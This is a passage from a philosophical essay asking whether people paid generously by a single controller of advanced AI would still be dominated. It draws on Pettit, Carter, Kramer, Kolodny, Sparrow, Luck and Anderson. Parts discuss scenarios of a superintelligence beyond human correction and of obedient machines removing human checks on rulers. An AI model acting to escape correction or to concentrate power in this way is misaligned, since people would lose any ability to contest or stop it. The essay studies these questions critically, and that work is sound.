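Cousin_it replies that having no reason to harm people is different from having a reason to look after them. The early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans, and that didn't protect them. An all-powerful ruler might create other beings it liked better than us, or keep some of us and discard the rest. If several controllers competed, those who spent least on ordinary people would tend to win, and even the 1% could disappear. A reader of the debate adds that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a secure ruler might shape everyone's opinions to be admired. Herd accepts that competition for social standing could remain a problem.

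Whether a gamble on concentrated control is worthwhile also depends on the welfare curve. Suppose someone now has $200,000 a year, and concentrated control will bring her $2 million if it goes well and the equivalent of $20,000 if it goes badly. Measured from the $20,000 level, her welfare today is 0.90 with γ = 2. With a 1% risk of the bad outcome, her expected welfare is 0.98, so she should accept the gamble, but with a 10% risk it is 0.89, so she should refuse. On the logarithmic curve, she should accept even a 10% risk, because her expected welfare is 4.1, compared with 2.3 today. Herd has far worse outcomes than $20,000 a year in mind, which would make the gamble less attractive. But he is comparing concentrated control with the spread of dangerous AI, and she might prefer the gamble to that.

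### Wants that wealth doesn't satisfy

Diminishing returns are plausible for comfort, since a second house adds less than the first, but less so for some other aims. Someone who wants to end suffering wherever there is life, or to bring her religion to other planets, can do about twice as much with twice the resources. Her welfare might then rise in proportion to her spending, and a citizen with $2 million could achieve a millionth of what a controller with $2 trillion could.

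Some aims are incompatible. If one person wants Mars left untouched and another wants it settled, making both richer won't satisfy both, and whoever controls the AI that would build the settlements will decide whether they get built.

A defender could answer that the fate of Mars has little to do with how well someone's life on Earth goes. That is reasonable if welfare means pleasure or comfort. It is harder to defend if welfare means getting what one wants, because some people want certain things for the distant future more than anything for themselves. Even if their disappointment doesn't count, the welfare of the people who will one day live on other planets does. Their lives could go much better or worse depending on what the controller decides, so someone who cares only about absolute welfare still has to ask whether it would decide well.

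Positional goods, whose value depends on how much other people have, are another exception. If everyone receives $2 million, the price of a house on a famous beach rises too, and most people are no closer to owning one. Alexander may be right that this isn't very harmful when the scarce things are artefacts. Losing an auction for an ancient vase doesn't affect a person's other choices, but who has the final say over AI may affect nearly all of them.

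### If having a say is part of a good life

People may also value having a say for its own sake, as part of living well. If so, it counts toward their welfare along with money. Suppose a person's total welfare is u(c) + s, where u(c) is her welfare from consumption c and s is what having a say adds. How much money would make up for losing her say?

On the logarithmic curve, some sum of money would always compensate a person for not having a say. If a say is worth s to her, her spending has to rise by a factor of e^s, which is about 2.7 when s is 1 and about 100 when s is 4.6. With γ = 2, there may be no such sum, because the gains from money are limited. Someone on $200,000 has only 0.10 left to gain from money, so no payment can compensate her if a say is worth more than that to her. Someone on $20,000 has 1.00 left to gain and might sensibly accept an offer that the richer person should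 refuse.

Herd doubts that s is large, because even in a democracy people don't have much of a say and don't feel that they do. In an electorate of billions, one vote will almost never decide anything. That is a good reason to think s is small if people value a say only as a chance to get their way, but a weaker one if they value belonging to a public that can remove its rulers, since every member of that public has this in full. Experiments on the control premium have measured s only for small choices.

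If s is above zero, a defender of the $2 million scenario can no longer claim that citizens lose nothing. She has to show that the money is worth more to them than the say they give up, which may be difficult for people who are already comfortable. But she has accepted only that lacking a say makes a person's life worse, not that it is bad for someone else to hold the power. If the AI systems ran on fixed rules that no one could change, citizens would have no more say than under a controller, and she would count the same loss. And if only the feeling of having a say matters, a controller could provide it by holding sham votes. This way of counting leaves out the reasons someone might have for objecting to sham votes, or for preferring fixed rules to a controller's discretion.

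## The argument that a kind master still takes away freedom

Neo-republican philosophers hold that a person is free when she doesn't depend on anyone else's will. ("Republican" here refers to the political thought of ancient Rome, not a modern party.) They think a controller who could change the rules at any moment would make citizens unfree in a way that fixed rules would not, so they would object to the $2 million scenario even if the controller never mistreated anybody.

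### From Roman law to Pettit

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has done more than anyone to develop this theory. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces it to a Roman contrast. A slave (*servus*) depended on the will of a master (*dominus*), while the law protected a free person (*liber*) in making a standard range of choices, whatever anyone else wanted. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that the Romans illustrated the contrast with a slave whose master is kind and gentle. Such a slave may do much as she likes, but the Romans still considered her unfree.

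The historian Quentin Skinner traced the idea in early modern politics in *Liberty Before Liberalism* (1998). English opponents of Charles I objected to his discretionary powers as well as to how he had used them, arguing that subjects who kept their property only by the king's goodwill were in the position of slaves. Pettit finds the same idea in the Italian city republics and among the revolutionaries of eighteenth-century America and France. In Dahl and Nexø's summary, Skinner and Pettit both argue that a husband can dominate his wife, a master his slave and an all-powerful king his subject without ever interfering with them.

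The argument is against the simpler view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. On that view, a slave is free whenever her master leaves her alone.

### Three conditions for domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it has the capacity to interfere with the other;
2. it can do so on an arbitrary basis;
3. the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

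*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes these conditions to argue that even a benevolent superintelligence would keep us as pets.

To *interfere* with someone, in Pettit's sense, is to remove one of her options, replace it with a different one, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. A controller could remove an option by cutting off her access to AI. It could replace an option by docking her payments whenever she criticised the controller, so that she could no longer do so without losing money. It could misrepresent her options by having the systems she relies on for advice mislead her.

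Pettit calls power *arbitrary* when it is unchecked, so a master's power is arbitrary whether or not he uses it fairly.

Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving home and managing one's own affairs. Someone who could interfere only with your choice of breakfast wouldn't make you an unfree person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that domination comes in degrees, so a controller could dominate people without total power over them.

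Applied to the kindly master, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is free in a choice only if nobody else can interfere in it at will.
2. The master can interfere at will in where the slave lives, whom she marries and what she says.
3. His kindness makes him unlikely to interfere, but leaves him able to.
4. Therefore the slave is not free in these choices, even in a year when he interferes in none of them.

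Premises 2 and 3 only describe the case, so the argument depends on premise 1. Pettit supports it with a more ordinary example, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her speak as she likes at election time. She speaks with his permission, which he could withdraw, so Pettit says she has latitude but lacks liberty.

Most of the support for premise 1 comes from our reactions to cases like these, and slavery is a poor test of what we are reacting to. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". The slave works without pay, the law treats her as property, and her master's heirs may sell her. Any of these could explain why we call her unfree. The employer case is a better test because the worker has wages and legal rights, but her employer could still take away her livelihood.

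### When power does not dominate

Pettit argues that governments can tax and punish people without dominating them. In 1997 he proposed a test of contestability, under which interference isn't arbitrary if the people affected can effectively contest a decision that ignores their interests or ideas. He required that people in every part of society be able to challenge whatever guides the state's actions. A controller that polled everyone each month and followed the results would still fail this test if it could stop polling whenever it liked. Sham votes fail for the same reason, even if people enjoy taking part in them.

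In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit put more weight on control. He argued that state coercion doesn't dominate citizens if they share equally in democratic control over it. Philosophers still disagree about what makes power arbitrary, and *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) distinguishes three answers. Frank Lovett, a political theorist, says that power is arbitrary when it is unconstrained. Pettit at first held that power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to track the interests of the people subject to it. More recently, he has held that it is arbitrary when those people don't control it.

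The choice between these definitions could decide whether a particular safeguard is good enough. Suppose a board of unelected guardians can remove the controller's directors for breaking published rules or neglecting the recipients' interests. This constrains the directors' power and makes them serve the recipients, so the safeguard may satisfy the first two definitions. It fails the third because the recipients control neither the directors nor the guardians. If nobody can check the guardians, they may themselves be masters under any of the definitions.

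Pettit uses the *eyeball test* to decide how much protection is enough. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. Because the test concerns good reasons, a slave fails it even if she defies her master, and a timid person may pass it despite feeling afraid. The test also doesn't require protection against every petty slight. Where social disapproval is enough to restrain a rich neighbour, the law needn't do more.

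### Why more money doesn't help

None of the three conditions depends on how much the dominated person has. If the controller raised the payment from $2 million to $20 million, it could cut someone off just as easily, and nobody would be better able to stop it. Pettit often uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in almost everything, yet Pettit thinks she is dominated because she needs his permission. She would still need it if he gave her a larger allowance.

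In ordinary life, money protects people from domination. Someone with savings can leave a bullying employer, hire a lawyer or move abroad. In the $2 million scenario, these defences work against everyone except the controller, because the controller supplies the money and the recipients can't use it to build a rival system.

The payments could still reduce domination in other relationships. Pettit lists spouses, employers and corporations among those who may hold arbitrary power, and somebody with $2 million a year could walk away from most of them. A garment worker who now fears her supervisor, her landlord and her husband might escape all three and have one distant master instead. A neo-republican would count that as a gain in freedom, but would have to weigh it against the controller's power, which covers more choices and which the recipients can't escape. If premise 1 is true, the kindly-master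 argument shows that the recipients lack an important kind of freedom at any level of wealth, but it doesn't show that everyone should turn the money down.

### The reply that only the chance of interference matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers who have written at length on measuring freedom, reject premise 1. They think a master limits a slave's freedom only to the extent that he is likely to interfere, so a master who is certain not to interfere takes away none of it.

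In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) counts a person as unfree to do something only if someone else has made it impossible for her. If your neighbour builds a wall you can't climb, you are unfree to enter his garden, but if he then opens a door in the wall and threatens to kill you for using it, you are free to enter. Carter defends this surprising result by comparing threats with offers. Both work by changing which option a person prefers, and an offer of $10,000 for not parking in a certain space will normally influence a driver more than a $10 fine for parking there. If the fine removed her freedom to park, the offer would too, and few people who think of freedom as an absence of obstacles believe that offers remove freedom.

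The threat does reduce what Carter calls overall freedom, because it prevents people from combining actions. A robber who demands "your money or your life" leaves the victim free to keep her money and free to walk away alive, but not to do both. Carter gives each combination of actions a probability, p, that someone would make it impossible if the person attempted it. Adding these up gives her *expected preclusion*,

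p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

and the larger this total is for a given set of combinations, the less free she is. Suppose we consider only a recipient's freedom to criticise the controller and her freedom to collect next year's payment. There are three sets of actions to count: criticising, collecting, and doing both. If the controller would certainly cut off its critics, it prevents the third set and her expected preclusion is 1. If there is a 20% chance that it would, her expected preclusion is 0.2. It needn't have issued any threat, or ever have punished anyone.

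Each probability in the sum is the chance that others would stop a recipient *if she tried*. Keeping quiet therefore doesn't make her freer, even though it makes actual interference less likely.

Carter can therefore agree with Pettit that unused power limits freedom, as long as there is some probability that its holder will use it. *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains that how free a person is today depends on how probable interference is today, not on whether it later happens. So a slave whose master never interfered with her was still less free if he might have done so.

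### A 1% chance each year

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the controller will turn on the recipients. The chance is the same every year, and a controller that turns never turns back. The probability that a recipient gets seventy untroubled years is

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49

or about 50%. On average she can expect 50 untroubled years out of the 70.

| Chance each year that the controller turns | Chance of 70 untroubled years | Average number of untroubled years |
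|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 18 |
| 1% | 49% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 68 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 70 |
| 0 | 100% | 70 |

On the probability view, even a 1% annual risk amounts to a large loss of freedom, even if the controller turns out to be kind for all seventy years. Defenders of the $2 million scenario therefore can't answer the kindly-master argument just by saying that the controller treats people well. Carter and Kramer would also ask how likely it is to keep doing so, and how it would treat someone who opposed it.

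The two views differ only when the probability of interference is zero because of the controller's own character. If courts or rival powers make interference impossible, Pettit agrees that there is no domination. But if the controller could interfere and is certain never to want to, Carter and Kramer think the recipients lose no freedom, while Pettit thinks they remain unfree. Kramer's example is a gentle giant who is far stronger and cleverer than his neighbours and could rule them all, but only wants to be left alone. Kramer thinks the giant does not reduce his neighbours' freedom.

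As Goldwater points out, Carter and Kramer concede that a slave's unfreedom is contingent, because it depends on the contingent fact that masters are likely to interfere with their slaves. Pettit thinks this view misses the necessary connection between slavery and unfreedom.

### Ingratiation and luck

Pettit's main answer, in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), builds on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that a prisoner can't make himself free by ceasing to want to leave, because the door stays locked. Pettit adds that the prisoner can't make himself free by flattering the warder either. If freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave could win it by flattering her master until he lost any wish to interfere. Pettit considers this absurd, because someone who has to flatter a master is behaving as unfree people do.

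Carter's idea of combinations of actions provides a reply. A prisoner who charms the warder into unlocking the door can leave, and it would be strange to deny that he has gained something. But he can't both leave and refuse to flatter the warder, because the warder would then stop him. Likewise, on the probability view, recipients who praise the controller to stay in its favour remain less free than people who could insult it and still collect their money. The need to ingratiate oneself therefore counts as a loss of freedom even without premise 1.

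This reply works only if the slave has to earn her master's goodwill. Suppose he would leave her alone whatever she did, so that she needn't flatter or obey him. Pettit would answer that she is just lucky to have such a master, and that a free person's freedom shouldn't depend on such luck. But most freedom depends on some kind of luck. Someone born under a sound constitution rather than a dictator is lucky, and we don't conclude that she is unfree. Pettit therefore has to show that depending on a master's character differs from depending on other kinds of luck.

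Pettit tries to separate the concern that someone is likely to interfere with you from the concern that someone already has power over you. A recipient's controller might have a 1% chance each year of turning on her, while a citizen's democracy has the same chance of falling to an equally harsh dictator. If nothing else differs, the two people are equally free on the probability view. Pettit would say that both should worry about the 1%, but that only the recipient has a second complaint, because she already lives under someone else's power.

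Many people would rather be the citizen, which seems to support Pettit. But their reason may be that citizens can do something about a threatened coup, such as voting out the plotters or keeping the army under civilian command, whereas recipients can do nothing about the controller. If the citizen were equally helpless and the risk were the same, her advantage would be much harder to see. She doesn't need anybody's permission to live as she does, but the recipient's controller would never refuse permission before it turned hostile, so the difference between them isn't obviously one of freedom.

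In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) asks whether republicans and liberals are describing the same thing in different words, or two different things that usually occur together. He has come to see this as an open question. If they are two things, Pettit may have identified a real wrong but mistakenly called it a loss of freedom.

### Kolodny's doubts about domination

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misnamed the complaint. He and Pettit have disagreed since at least *On the People's Terms*, which Kolodny reviewed anonymously for the publisher. In the acknowledgements, Pettit calls Kolodny's alternative "a source of constant challenges". Kolodny criticised the republican theory at length in *The Pecking Order* (2023), and Pettit replied in his 2026 paper.

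One of Kolodny's criticisms is that domination, as republicans define it, would be everywhere. If the possibility of interference is enough for domination, and if groups can dominate as well as individuals, then your neighbours dominate you, because they could unite and drive you from your home. No constitution could prevent this, since the people who enforce it could also unite against you. If nobody could escape domination, avoiding it would be no reason to prefer a democracy to a controller.

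Pettit replies that Kolodny conflates two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, or it may only be possible *that* such an agent will come to exist. Pettit counts only the first as domination. His example is a café full of hostile racists. They dominate a customer who walks in if each knows that the others would back him up in telling her to leave. If they are equally hostile but don't know that they agree, they aren't yet an agent with power over her, though they could easily become one.

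Pettit's distinction is reasonable, but it has the awkward result that the customer becomes unfree at the moment the others realise they agree, even if none of them intends to act on it. Kolodny also objects that people with this much power over someone are likely to find out that they have it. Pettit accepts this and says that domination is then likely but hasn't yet begun. The dispute matters less in the $2 million scenario, because a single controller already exists, can act as one, and knows what its systems can do, so it would dominate the recipients even on Pettit's narrower account.

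Kolodny's other criticism is that words like "mastery" and "servitude" refer to one person ranking below another. He thinks exposure to another's will is objectionable mainly when it puts someone in that lower position. Pettit answers that a master is by definition someone with power over others, and that the people under him will complain about what he could do to them before they complain about their rank. He accepts that freedom from such power and equality of rank draw on the same examples, slavery and caste, but concludes that they are separate ideals.

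The disagreement matters when the controller is a company or a state. Kolodny thinks ranking a person below an organisation is a kind of category mistake, so on his account the recipients' complaint about inferiority would have to be against the individuals who run it. Pettit holds that the organisation itself can be the master.

One way to test the two diagnoses is to imagine that the company's directors are as exposed to its decisions as everyone else. They follow procedures that none of them can change alone, and the company could cut any of them off as easily as it could a recipient. Everyone then lives under the company's power, though no person ranks below another. Anyone who still objects to this arrangement has a reason to think that Pettit identified the complaint correctly, while anyone who no longer objects was probably objecting to rank.

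### What remains if only probability counts

Someone who accepts the probability view has to concede that power does not take away freedom if its holder would certainly never use it to interfere, whatever anyone did. That person also has to treat a controller's trustworthy character and a constitutional check as two ways of achieving the same thing, and prefer whichever makes interference less likely.

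She can keep Pettit's other main claim, that good treatment doesn't make people free. To show that the recipients lose little freedom, a defender of the controller would have to show that interference is very unlikely in every future year, even against critics and rivals who have not yet provoked it. A kind controller's power also passes to successors who may not be kind. If a new controller took over every ten years, and each had a 95% chance of being kind, the chance of seven kind controllers in a row would be about 70%. On this view, external checks are valuable because they can keep the risk of interference low even when a successor's character is unknown.

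More money doesn't reduce the risk by itself, so this part of the argument also holds at any level of wealth. But because democracies can fail too, it makes the case against a controller depend on how the two risks compare. If a democracy had a 2% chance each year of collapsing into tyranny, its citizens would have a 24% chance of avoiding tyranny for seventy years. Under a controller with a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a tyrant, the figure would be 93%. If the two were otherwise alike, someone who cares only about probability should say that the controller's subjects are freer, but Pettit would say that those subjects are unfree from the first year.

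## Whether those who control advanced AI would be such masters

Philosophers who apply the kindly-master argument to AI have mostly imagined the master as a machine, asking what it would be like to live alongside a superintelligence that wished us well. In the $2 million scenario, the master is a person, company or government that uses AI as a tool. This difference makes the argument weaker in some ways and stronger in others.

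### Sparrow on friendly superintelligence

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers got control they might keep us as pets, "if we're lucky". Sparrow observes that many people who worry about superintelligence try to make it friendly, so that it keeps serving our interests. He thinks we would be unfree even if they succeeded. A friendly superintelligence could still interfere in anyone's choices whenever it liked, so it would meet Pettit's conditions for domination.

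One reply is that a friendly AI would ask us what we wanted and then carry it out, more like a civil service than a legislature. Sparrow answers that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". By this he means that a government must justify what it does in terms its citizens accept, and that if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could be very good at listening and explaining. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, so it would listen only for as long as it wanted to.

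A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us doesn't satisfy Sparrow either, because it could still harm us if it wanted to. Its design would have to make such a desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would count as an agent. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous, since its idea of our interests might differ from ours and we couldn't correct it.

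Sparrow concludes that fear of superintelligence is a reason to stop the research rather than to try to make superintelligence friendlier. He allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become AI's pets, but the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed". His argument therefore counts strongly against accepting AI abundance on those terms, but does not rule it out.

### Luck's reply

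Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want no friendly super-AI to exist.
4. Therefore we should want no friendly super-AI to exist.

Two further steps support premise 3:

5. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want nothing to exist that could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
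6. A friendly super-AI could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.

Luck then replaces the super-AI with God, understood as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good agent. He finds that all of Sparrow's reasons still apply. God might consult us before acting, but we couldn't overthrow God, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. If the argument is sound, we should want God not to exist, so anyone who would welcome God's existence has to reject one of its premises.

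Luck rejects premise 1. He imagines a future in which a friendly AI that can't act against our interests helps us build a life of endless luxury. We become corrupt and fearful, and destroy every other civilisation in the galaxy to protect what we have. In a second future, the AI can act against our interests, and it stops us. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates us, so we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while something can still interfere when interfering is right. He compares this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's view that parents should dominate their children as little as they can, but shouldn't give up the power altogether, because their children would lose the care and intimacy they need.

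The galaxy example is good evidence that someone should be able to stop us from committing atrocities, but weaker evidence that this power should be beyond anyone's control. A constitutional court can stop a majority from persecuting a minority, and other institutions can check the court. In Luck's example, nobody is left to do the checking because all of humanity is the aggressor. An AI controller would face few decisions of that kind. Parents' power over a child also ends when the child grows up, and Luck agrees that adults don't share children's vulnerabilities.

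### When the master is human

Sparrow's main point also applies to those who control AI, because domination depends on what the controller can do, whether in person or through AI. Sparrow comes close to saying this himself. He suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook domination partly because some of the organisations that fund them already have vast power over the users of their products.

Luck's defence doesn't apply well to people who control advanced AI, because it requires a master who knows when interference is right and interferes only then. God has these qualities by definition, and Luck isn't confident that a super-AI would have them. A human controller could ask an honest AI for advice but wouldn't have to follow it. People also change with age, illness and flattery, and when they die someone else takes over. A machine with stable goals might therefore be a more predictable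 master than a succession of humans.

A human master is easier to deal with than a superintelligent AI in another way. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligent system that honestly tries to do its job under a limited mandate, which human institutions can suspend and must periodically renew. Rost finds that this system fails four of six requirements for good government for structural reasons. Better institutions might repair two of these failures, but not domination. To contest a decision, people must be able to tell when it neglects their interests, and Rost argues that they can do this only if rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

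A human controller has a mind comparable to other people's, so they can guess at his motives and see through his excuses. But if he defends a decision by citing an AI analysis that nobody else can follow, the same difficulty arises even though a human gave the order. Citizens with equally capable AI could check the analysis, but in the $2 million scenario the controller decides who has access to that AI.

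The most important difference is how many people the controller needs. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, points out that anyone who lives among other people is vulnerable to their combining against him, "kings, presidents and generals too". In one of his examples, a president, a defence minister and a military chief must turn their keys at the same moment to launch a nuclear strike, so none of them can launch it alone. If machines turned the other two keys on the president's orders, he could.

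AI could do the same to government in general. Rulers who wanted to seize their critics' property have needed clerks to find it, police to take it and guards to keep it, and any of them could refuse. Their refusal doesn't depend on the ruler's character, so even a republican who gives no weight to kindness can count it as a check. It has often been a poor check, because soldiers have carried out terrible orders, and soldiers who can disobey a tyrant can also overthrow an elected government. But if obedient machines replace the clerks, police and guards, and nothing else constrains the ruler, his critics are protected only by his own restraint.

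### Three arrangements

Sparrow's two-part test can apply to human controllers. The people affected must be able to demand reasons from the controller and to stop the controller if the reasons are bad. Whether they can depends on who the controller is and where they live.

**A single company under ordinary law.** Pettit gives the example of lifeguards, who would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A company that decides who may use the most capable AI has this sort of power over much more of life. Pettit holds that the basic liberties people need vary with technology. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that these liberties increasingly depend on AI systems, so that even systems that seem harmless can dominate citizens.

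Ordinary law protects the company's users against fraud and broken contracts, but it generally leaves a company much freedom to choose its customers and change its terms. If the law does no more than that, the company dominates everyone who depends on its AI. A legislature could help by giving people a right of access and an appeal to an independent body, as some countries do for water or electricity. That would help people who can vote for the legislature more than users abroad, whose protection would depend on a legislature they can't vote for.

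A regulator would also have to understand what it regulates. Rost describes how legislators supervising a central bank can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. But all of them require an outsider who can judge the bank's work. If only the company's own AI could judge what the company was doing, all the checks on the company would weaken together. And if the courts and the police came to run on that AI, the company would dominate the state as well.

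In a state with working courts and elections, the payments could be a legal right. A citizen who lost hers could sue, and voters could remove a government that had cut everyone off. On Pettit's theory, citizens must also be disposed to resist a government that ignores the courts or cancels an election, because otherwise they vote only with its permission. Simpson concludes that Pettit's theory doesn't strictly require elections. A state could instead learn what people want from, say, their browsing records, as long as it gave everyone equal influence and the people could force it to comply.

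AI threatens this power to resist more than it threatens the elections. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, explain that people can resist only if each expects others to join in. They think resistance may fail where the authorities intimidate people, or where "bread and circuses" have made them indifferent. A payment of $2 million a year might make people indifferent, although people with secure incomes can also better afford to protest. Control of automated police and soldiers matters more than the payment. If the executive alone directs them, it dominates the citizens even if it holds honest elections. If courts, the legislature and local governments each control some of them, citizens may keep enough power to avoid domination.

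Foreigners are worse off in either case. A state that can use its AI to interfere in other countries dominates the people there, however well its courts and elections work at home.

**A coalition of states acting on everyone else.** A citizen of a member state has some control through her own government, though other members may outvote it. The European Union shows how weak this control can be. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law should be left to member states, and if enough of them do so within eight weeks, the European Commission has to review the proposal. According to Rost, this first happened in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected. The Commission withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of support among governments, but it could have carried on.

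People outside the coalition can't even vote for any of its governments, and if its AI is far ahead of everyone else's, their own governments can't resist it. The coalition therefore dominates them, even if it has no parliament or headquarters. Pettit counts a team as an agent that can dominate if its members have agreed on set responses to a few situations. States that had agreed only to cut off AI services to any country that built a rival system would qualify. Letting outsiders bring complaints to a court would meet the demand for reasons, but the coalition would still dominate them if it could ignore the court's rulings.

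### Could anyone escape domination?

Simpson's paper gives a more detailed version of Kolodny's complaint that your neighbours could always unite against you. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could control him, though none could alone. If one master is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave is at the mercy of each kind master, since either could join the hostile one. If all three are kind, two would have to change their minds instead of one, but the slave still does as he likes only because they let him, and he still has reason to flatter them. Simpson concludes that they dominate him together, although none does so alone.

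This creates a dilemma for Pettit. If the people are strong enough to stop their government, they are also strong enough to crush any individual, so they dominate everyone. If they aren't, the government dominates everyone. Complete freedom from domination is therefore impossible, even in a society of saints, because only the saints' own goodness would stop them from crushing someone.

Lovett and Pettit reply, as Pettit does to Kolodny, that people who could unite against someone have no power over her until they have a plan and know they would back one another. Two strangers who live beside a woman's jogging route and would both like to attack her usually lack both, so they aren't what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team. Citizens can be a capable team against a government that abuses its power, because they remember past protests and have organisations ready to act, but they aren't one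 against a random neighbour, because others would probably condemn anyone who proposed attacking her.

This answers the dilemma if enough societies are like that, but it depends on how hard it is to organise. Lovett and Pettit admit that when there are only a few masters, two of them may combine very easily. The slave would then have good reason to fear them, although on this theory they wouldn't dominate him yet. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen thinks that republican freedom might be possible but that its demand for protection is too vague to give a definite answer.

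Republicans can also fall back on the claim that domination comes in degrees and should be minimised. Simpson objects that domination by groups is severe, as minorities who have faced mobs know. Even so, thinking in degrees still lets us compare a controller with a democracy. The neighbours would have to find one another, agree and act in public, while a controller with obedient machines could act against anyone without having to persuade others.

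Simpson would drop the requirement that the check on power come from outside its holder. He thinks people can be free when others restrain themselves, so freedom depends on civic virtue. A kindly master's virtue would then seem to count in his favor. But if one person or a small group controlled advanced AI, everyone's freedom would depend on their virtue, whereas a democracy can survive many bad citizens if enough of the others are decent.

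### Whether rival controllers help

Suppose three companies control equally capable AI instead of one. Their rivalry would help people in some ways and endanger them in others.

If the worst a company can do is refuse to serve someone, more companies are better. Let each have a 10% chance of turning away a particular critic, and suppose that they decide independently. She loses access altogether only if all three refuse, and the chance of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if each company could attack her on its own, for example with drones or fabricated evidence, she is safe only if all three leave her alone. With a 10% chance of attack from each, the chance that at least one attacks is

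1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

compared with 10% under a single company. She has an exit from the refusals, but for the attacks she just has more masters.

Rival AI companies might deter one another from attacking. Rost examines only a single superintelligent system, but notes that several systems with different aims, each checking the others, would change his analysis of domination and might ease some of the problems he finds. But a company that protects a person from its rivals does so by choice, so she depends on its goodwill unless she can compel it to defend her.

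Exit matters to republicans as well as to people who count probabilities. Pettit doesn't demand protection against trivial penalties, and being turned away by one company is fairly trivial if an equally good one will take you. He also reports Kolodny's view that inferiority is less objectionable when people can easily escape it. But exit protects users only if leaving is easy and the rival companies accept newcomers and don't act together. Three companies that already shared a blacklist would be a capable team in Lovett and Pettit's sense, and would dominate their users much as Simpson's three masters dominate the slave. Three companies could coordinate in this way far more easily than strangers along a jogging route could.

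If the rivals are states, leaving means emigrating, and a state can close its borders. Someone in a small country without advanced AI might gain little from the rivalry between two large ones, since both could interfere with her at home and neither would have to let her in.

Customers usually have some power over a company because it loses their money if they leave. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes republican liberty as a kind of "antipower", which lets people exercise power in return over those who govern their lives. In the $2 million scenario, however, the controller pays the recipients. If a recipient leaves for a rival, the first controller saves $2 million a year and the rival has to pay it. Controllers might then compete to get rid of recipients rather than attract them. If the payments came from a fund that no AI company controlled, the recipients would be customers again, and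 a company that treated them badly could lose their business.

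## Arguments that people should stand as equals

Someone who doesn't fear the controller could still object to the $2 million scenario because it places a few people above everyone else. Relational egalitarians, who think equality is about how people stand towards one another, base a theory of justice on this objection.

### Enough to stand as an equal

Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, criticised philosophers who thought justice should compensate people for bad luck, such as being born without much talent. She pointed out that movements for equality had instead fought systems, such as caste, that ranked some people above others and let those on top command, exclude or despise those below. In her account, two people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles the other can accept. Among equals, nobody has to "bow and scrape" to get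 a hearing. Samuel Scheffler, another relational egalitarian, describes the aim as "a society whose members relate to one another on a footing of equality" (quoted in *Affirmative action and relational egalitarianism*).

Anderson's theory also has a threshold. She thinks people are entitled, throughout their lives, to whatever they need to escape oppression and to function as equal citizens. In the United States that includes being able to read English but not having a doctorate in literature, and decent food but not a gourmet's dinner. For votes, however, the threshold is an equal number for everyone. Once people have what they need to function as equals, she writes, further inequalities of income "do not seem so troubling in themselves". She would accept less inequality where the rich can more easily turn money into status or political influence.

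Anderson is therefore close to Frankfurt on money, but she opposes anyone who is as indifferent to unequal power as he is to unequal wealth. She could accept the controller's directors keeping $2 trillion each if the money bought them no influence over anyone else. But $2 million a year would not bring the recipients up to her threshold, because they have no part in deciding how the most capable AI is used. A larger payment wouldn't help, since she holds that "private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression".

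### Rank without domination

Kolodny's *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* gives a more exact account of what it means to rank below someone. In an ongoing relation between two people, High and Lowe, Lowe can be inferior because High has more power over Lowe than Lowe has over High, because High has more authority, meaning that people generally obey High's commands, or because High receives more regard, such as respect and courtesy. Introducing *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2024) claims that fair shares and protected rights aren't enough to make sense of many familiar political ideas, and that we also need an objection to inferiority.

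Kolodny's evidence comes from complaints that are hard to explain in any other way. Suppose a boss has equally good business reasons to dismiss a worker and to keep him, and tells him he can stay if he washes the boss's car. The worker had no claim to the job, so the offer gives him an option that nobody owed him, yet it still seems wrong. Kolodny argues that the boss's position exists for efficient production, and that by using it to get his car washed, the boss makes the worker subject to him personally. An AI controller would likewise make people subject to it if it offered them its best AI, which it owed to nobody, in return for praise.

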